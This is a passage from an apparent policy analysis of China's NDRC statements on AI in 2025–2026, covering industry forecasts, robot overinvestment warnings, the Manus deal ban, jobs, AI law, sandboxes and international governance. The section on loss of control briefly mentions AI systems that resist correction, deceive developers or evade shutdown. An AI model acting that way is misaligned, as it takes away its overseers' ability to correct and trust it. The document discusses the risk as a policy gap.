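The meaning of "core" also varies. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that an institute under Li's ministry forecast 12.6 trillion yuan by 2030 for the "core industries" of the smart economy. That is more than Zheng's total for all AI-related industries, although the core should be smaller than the whole.

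The 10 trillion figure also predates Zheng's time as chair. In the national AI plan of July 2017, which the NDRC helped to write, the State Council set 2030 goals of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion for related industries, with an interim goal of more than 5 trillion for related industries by 2025. Starting from 5 trillion, Zheng's forecast would require growth of about 14.9 per cent a year, but that starting figure is a goal, not a measurement. If the definition has not changed, the core industry passed its 2030 goal five years early. Zheng may have based his forecast on new calculations, but he probably repeated the 2017 target.

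Zheng said the draft Five-Year Plan contained 109 major projects, according to Xinmin Evening News (2026). The largest group, with 28 projects, came under new quality productive forces. Another 25 were for public well-being and 23 for infrastructure. He said that some industrial projects, including the computing network, would need hundreds of billions or even trillions of yuan.

### From pilot projects to wide use

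By 3 November 2026 the NDRC was talking less about the size of the AI industry and more about who uses AI. Wang Ruomeng, the other deputy head of the high-technology department on the panel, said AI was moving from laboratories into factories, fields and offices. She said farmers were using less pesticide and fertiliser, and that AI agents in finance, logistics and foreign trade could check contracts, file customs and tax declarations, and assess insurance claims.

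Wang's figures for smart factories vary widely by category. National Business Daily reported her total of more than 56,000. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) gives more than 10,000 because it counts only "advanced-level" factories, where AI is common in quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis. Fewer than one in five smart factories seem to have reached that level.

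She described the next stage of AI Plus as work on "points, lines and surfaces", which Yicai reported in some detail:

- The points are individual tasks, starting with dangerous or exhausting ones such as mining, work at height and disaster rescue.
- The lines are whole industries. National test bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care will bring together computing power, models and data to solve problems that many firms share.
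- The surface is the system of rules, including plans for key industries and a guide to classifying uses of AI.

The test bases are the most promising part, because they address difficulties that Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, described to China Daily. Yang said the models were not the main obstacle to using AI widely in manufacturing. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, their production lines differ, and projects cost a lot. A small parts maker can't easily pay to adapt a model to one production line. A shared base could do some of that work once for many firms, though every factory would still have to fit the result to its own machines.

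Yang also said that AI's contribution to growth would depend in the short term on investment in computing infrastructure. If so, AI is for now raising GDP mostly through spending on construction and equipment. The productivity gains that Xi's definition requires would come later, if users find enough uses for AI.

### Are the terms too elastic to test?

A sceptic could say that claims made in these terms can never be proved wrong. Almost any successful company can count as a new quality productive force. China Daily's definition of an emerging pillar industry requires high technological content, fast growth and a strong effect on the rest of the economy, but sets no threshold for any of them. Officials could also widen the definition of "AI-related" until the total reaches 10 trillion yuan, or switch to promoting the smart economy if AI Plus disappoints.

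The best reply is that the broad terms are meant to give thousands of officials a direction, and that the more detailed policies under them can be tested. Anyone can check whether the 28 projects go ahead, whether the test bases open and whether companies use them. The NDRC can also cite the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy, which has a published definition. It rose from 7.8 per cent in 2020 to more than 10.5 per cent in 2025, against a target of 10 per cent. The share could have fallen short, so this was a real test, although it covers much more than AI.

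This reply works for AI Plus as a programme. It works less well for new quality productive forces, because Xi named a measurable hallmark, total factor productivity, and the 2026 plan report gives no figure for it. It doesn't work for the forecast for AI-related industries, which has no baseline or list of industries, so nobody outside the NDRC could show in 2030 that it had failed. The pillar-industry forecast is much better, with six named industries, a starting figure and a date. But the starting figure was a "preliminary estimate", and the low-altitude economy in particular has no obvious boundary. If the NDRC published the output of each of the six industries every year, outsiders could see whether they were growing by 10.8 per cent or 14.9 per cent, or only appeared to grow because they had been redefined.

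## Overinvestment, jobs and safety: what the NDRC says should be restrained

NDRC officials often say that AI should develop in a "healthy and orderly" way (健康有序), a phrase that covers several worries. In August 2026 Li Chao used it while telling local governments not to rush into robots. That November it appeared in a question to Wang Ruomeng about unsafe algorithms and ethics.

Wasted investment, lost jobs and unsafe AI need different remedies, and reducing one can make another worse. For example, moving investment from robot makers that would go bankrupt to those whose robots work well would waste less capital, but those robots would be more likely to replace workers.

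### Warnings against a rush into AI and robots

On 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council issued its main AI Plus document, Zhang Kailin, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-technology department, warned against too much enthusiasm for it: "We will resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach." Zhang wanted provinces to build on their own resources and industries and to complement one another. The NDRC was following Xi, who had cautioned against excessive local government investment in AI a month earlier (Fortune, 2025).

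Zhang didn't specify which part of the sector had too much investment. Data centres were an obvious candidate, since many new ones stood partly idle. But Nurmamat reported in *China doubles down on AI* that the NDRC also pledged stronger support for computing capacity. Tan and Ouyang (2025) reported in *AI set for greater policy support* that Zhang promised more investment support for major AI projects at the same briefing. Shares in the chip designer Cambricon fell as much as 11 per cent that day, but the company had itself just warned investors about how fast its share price had risen, so the fall is poor evidence that the NDRC cooled the market.

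Li Chao gave the better-known warning, about humanoid robots, on 27 November 2025. According to Huanqiu's Chinese report, she said that frontier industries, including embodied intelligence, had always had to balance "speed" and "bubbles". China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, and the number was still rising. More than half were start-ups or had come from other industries. She called this good for innovation, but said the country had to guard against too many near-identical products, which would leave less room for research and development.

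Foreign headlines made this sound stronger than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that the NDRC had warned of a bubble forming, and described the warning as a rare official expression of concern. Zhang and Woo, for Reuters, stayed closer to her words. MLex's *China outlines plan to advance development of embodied-intelligence industry* (2025) reported that she was responding to concerns about a potential bubble, so she may have taken the word from the question. She did not say that a bubble existed or that investors were paying too much. The official English account, Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025), does not use the word "bubble".

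Li Chao also said that the industry was growing by more than 50 per cent a year, and cited a market forecast on the scale of 100 billion yuan for 2030. Xinhua reported that the Development Research Center of the State Council expected a market of 400 billion yuan that year. The forecasts may be compatible if the one she cited gave only an order of magnitude. Still, nobody can say whether 150 companies are too many without a better estimate of their future sales.

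Investors still put more money into embodied intelligence companies, which raised roughly 20 billion yuan in more than fifty funding rounds in the first quarter of 2026, a record and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *Efficiency or Employment?* (2026). Wang Feili, an analyst at UBS Securities, said that many of the robots were going to research institutes, data collection centres and entertainment venues. Sales to these buyers can grow quickly, but they are not evidence that factories want the robots.

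Li Chao's next remarks on robots, on 22 May 2026, were mostly promotional. She wanted training facilities and test bases to be built faster, so that robots would "enter factories, malls, and homes" as well as take part in competitions. Zhitongcaijing's account contains no warning about the number of companies.

On 28 August 2026, Li Chao gave a long and enthusiastic answer about robots that ended in caution. She compared robots to growing children who change every year, as Yicai reported, and said that the larger robot companies had earned 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 24.5 per cent. She then told localities to find a role that suited them and to avoid blindly following the trend and all rushing in at once. This was by now standard wording, close to what Zhang Kailin had said a year before.

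### Can the NDRC promote and restrain the same industry?

A planner can, in principle, want both a bigger robot industry and fewer companies making the same robot. To achieve both, the NDRC says regions should specialise and the industry should have rules for entry and exit.

On 3 November 2026, Ren Zhongbao described the regional part for the emerging pillar industries, which include intelligent robots. National Business Daily reported that the NDRC would use plans, projects and policies to get each region to choose a direction "scientifically and rationally", treating the whole country as a single chessboard. Under such a scheme, a province with many car factories might make robot joints, while another with large hospitals might test nursing robots.

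Restraint is difficult because each promise of central support also signals to local governments where to invest. A city that builds a robot park gets the jobs and the tax revenue, while much of the cost of oversupply falls on companies elsewhere. The NDRC can refuse central funds or project approvals, but it has less control over private venture capital. In the published accounts of these warnings, no official names a province that should stay out of AI or a project that the NDRC has turned down, and most provinces could probably claim that AI investment is "suited to local conditions" there.

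The entry and exit rules that Li Chao promised in November 2025, alongside industry standards and an evaluation system, could do more. She gave no details, but such rules might require a robot to pass a safety test before sale, or make it easier for a failing company to merge or close. Strict entry rules could also reduce competition if established companies used them to keep out the start-ups she had just praised.

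By August 2026 she was talking about standards instead, and neither Yicai's nor Xinhua's account of her remarks that month mentions market entry or exit. A draft national guide, then out for public comment, called for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Common standards would help small companies by making it cheaper to move an AI model from one robot body to another. They wouldn't determine which companies should leave the market.

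She said that China's main chip foundries had used more than 90 per cent of their capacity in the first half of 2026, a sign that customers wanted the chips. For robots she gave revenue and growth, but not the share doing paid work, which would be better evidence of demand.

### An order instead of a warning: the Manus case

The NDRC went much further on 27 April 2026, when it announced that its office for the security review of foreign investment had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). Meta, an American company, had agreed to buy Manus for about 2 billion dollars. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

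The NDRC's one-line statement did not name Meta, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by OPB. The NDRC cited laws and regulations but gave no reason. The Associated Press inferred, plausibly, that the transfer of advanced technology had worried Beijing.

In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes that this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. Analysts cited in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) thought it could set a precedent. Without published reasons, other founders can't easily tell which deals the NDRC would allow.

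The Manus decision had a responsible office, a named target and legal force, all of which the warnings about robots lacked. Blocking one sale is also much easier than persuading more than thirty provincial governments to invest in different things.

### Jobs

The NDRC has said less about workers than about investment, but it became more specific during 2026. On 17 April Fu Jiuling, head of its Department of Industrial Development, said the aim of making industry "intelligent" was to raise efficiency and "not simply replace workers", according to Gasgoo. He acknowledged that the technology both destroys and creates jobs, but said industrial employment had held steady at around 110 million during 2021–2025.

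That figure is only mildly reassuring. A steady total can hide large movements between occupations, and for much of the period few factories used the AI agents that the government is now promoting. The NDRC's hopes for growth are also in tension with protecting jobs, because higher productivity lets a company make the same amount with fewer people. Employment then falls unless sales grow or workers find jobs elsewhere.

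At a Shanghai government briefing on 7 July, Wang Ruomeng suggested one way to reduce the conflict, which was to use AI first for dangerous, dirty, tiring or heavy work, where employers may already struggle to find people. Li Chao made a similar argument for robots in August. These priorities are sensible, but they do little to reassure office workers, and in November Wang praised AI agents that check contracts and file tax declarations.

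Wang added on 3 November that the government would strengthen monitoring and early warning of job losses, adapt social insurance to new kinds of work and provide a basic safety net. It would also add new occupations, such as model trainer and data annotator, to the national classification of jobs. Wang was largely passing on cabinet policy. Yicai reported his answer alongside a recent State Council document on AI and employment, which called for "effectively" slowing the replacement of workers.

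He did not say who would do the monitoring, or what would happen if they found a problem. The human resources ministry is the most likely candidate, since National Business Daily carried a headline in July about the ministry's plans for a system to assess AI's effects on employment.

### AI legislation, sandboxes and incident reports

Wang's July remarks also contain the NDRC's most compact statement of its AI policy for 2026–2030. He listed five lines of work, according to National Business Daily's report of the Shanghai briefing:

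1. **Innovation:** research on models, computing power and data, with more basic science.
2. **Use:** opening valuable settings to AI and creating model applications, with attention to jobs.
3. **Cooperation within the industry:** better matching of software and hardware, room for both open and closed models, and regional specialisation.
4. **Openness:** international cooperation, open-source technology and help for developing countries.
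5. **Safety and control:** faster AI legislation and protection against data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks.

Wang mentioned safety last, in one sentence. Four months later he answered the question about healthy and orderly development much more fully.

He first said that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, which would be the main framework for more specific rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Safety standards and ethical rules would cover an AI system's whole life cycle. Because the technology changes quickly, officials would review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit.

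The second part concerned how regulators behave. Wang promised transition periods, clear requirements and advice to help companies comply at lower cost. The NDRC would also support "regulatory sandboxes" in different fields, where companies try out products under supervision while some of the usual rules are relaxed. Wang said each sandbox would need procedures for applying, testing, using the product and leaving, and a plan for containing harm. For instance, a hospital might test a diagnostic system on a limited number of patients, with doctors checking each result, before regulators decided whether to allow wider use.

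Third, he divided responsibility among government departments, industry bodies, companies and the public. Wang said the government would "push" developers and operators to become more aware of risk, disclose safety risks promptly, and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. This could be the most useful part of his answer, because regulators can't learn from failures that companies keep quiet. But he didn't define an incident, set a deadline for reports or specify a penalty for failing to report.

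The fourth part covered AI's effects on society and included the measures on jobs. Wang promised better ways to trace misuse, action against crimes committed with AI and special protection for children and the elderly. He also wanted to prevent addiction to AI and emotional dependence on it.

| Measure, 3 November 2026 | Who would act | Deadline | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI law | Unstated | None | Aim |
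| Regulatory sandboxes | NDRC | None | Commitment with an owner |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers and operators, with no agency to receive the reports | None | Aim |
| Monitoring of job losses | Unstated | None | Aim |

Wang presented all of this as work for the five-year period, so the closest he came to giving a date was 2030. He named the NDRC as the body that would act only for the sandboxes, and he did not say how many there would be or in which fields. The law is even less certain, because the NPC or its Standing Committee would have to pass it.

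### Does the NDRC address loss of control?

Some AI researchers worry that an advanced system could pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist correction. A law against deepfakes would do little about this risk, because it targets misuse, where the system does what a harmful user wants.

Wang came closest to the subject in July, when he said that AI must be "used by humans and controlled by humans" (为人类所用、为人类所控). On its own this could refer to loss of control, but the risks he listed just before it were data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, which are all things that people do with AI or that happen to people's data. In November he named the risks of algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence.

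The phrase therefore states a principle without describing the danger. In the accounts of their 2026 remarks, neither Wang nor the other NDRC officials discuss models that deceive their developers or evade shutdown. They also don't propose a test for such behaviour or a capability level at which a company should stop. Incident reporting might catch some cases if the eventual rules define an incident broadly enough.

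Wang touched on the topic again on 3 November, while answering a question about international cooperation. He said that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026, and that a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international emergency, according to a Caiwen report on Sina. He did not name the incidents or the model. The incidents may have involved criminals using AI, a system acting on its own, or both.

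### International governance

The NDRC's international statements emphasise access to AI more than restraint. On 17 June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice-chair of the NDRC, spoke at a State Council briefing on a white paper about global governance. According to The Paper, he said that AI governance affected the fate of all humanity and that the United Nations should be the main channel for it. He also said that China would manage risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation between regulators, but he spent more of his answer on training for developing countries, open-source technology and opposition to "technological monopoly".

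Zhou said this less than two months after the NDRC blocked the sale of Manus. The two positions are compatible, since a country can let foreigners download its models but not buy its companies. They show that the NDRC's idea of openness applies more to technology than to ownership.

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the NDRC and other departments published an action plan for AI cooperation. The plan, which Securities Times printed, has eight parts: data, computing power, open source, applications, skills, standards, safety and ethics. Under the safety part, countries would share information on cyber threats, cooperate in emergencies, prevent accidental and deliberate misuse, and study how to make AI easier to explain. The ethics part covers privacy, racism and algorithmic bias, and includes a call for AI to be "controllable and trustworthy". The plan has no budget or timetable,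 and most of its actions depend on other governments agreeing to take part.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Wang said on 3 November that 38 countries had joined as founding members and that China was working to make it operational, according to China Daily. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, told the newspaper that the organization aimed to combine governance with development and could help countries with limited AI capabilities take part.

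At the same briefing Wang called for countries to notify each other of vulnerabilities, warn each other of risks and coordinate their responses. These proposals are more practical than the general principles in the July plan, and governments could start on them without agreeing on a complete set of rules. But he did not say whether the new organization would manage this work. Companies and governments would also have to reveal weaknesses in their own models to foreign rivals, and Wang did not explain how China would persuade them, or whether it would disclose its own first.
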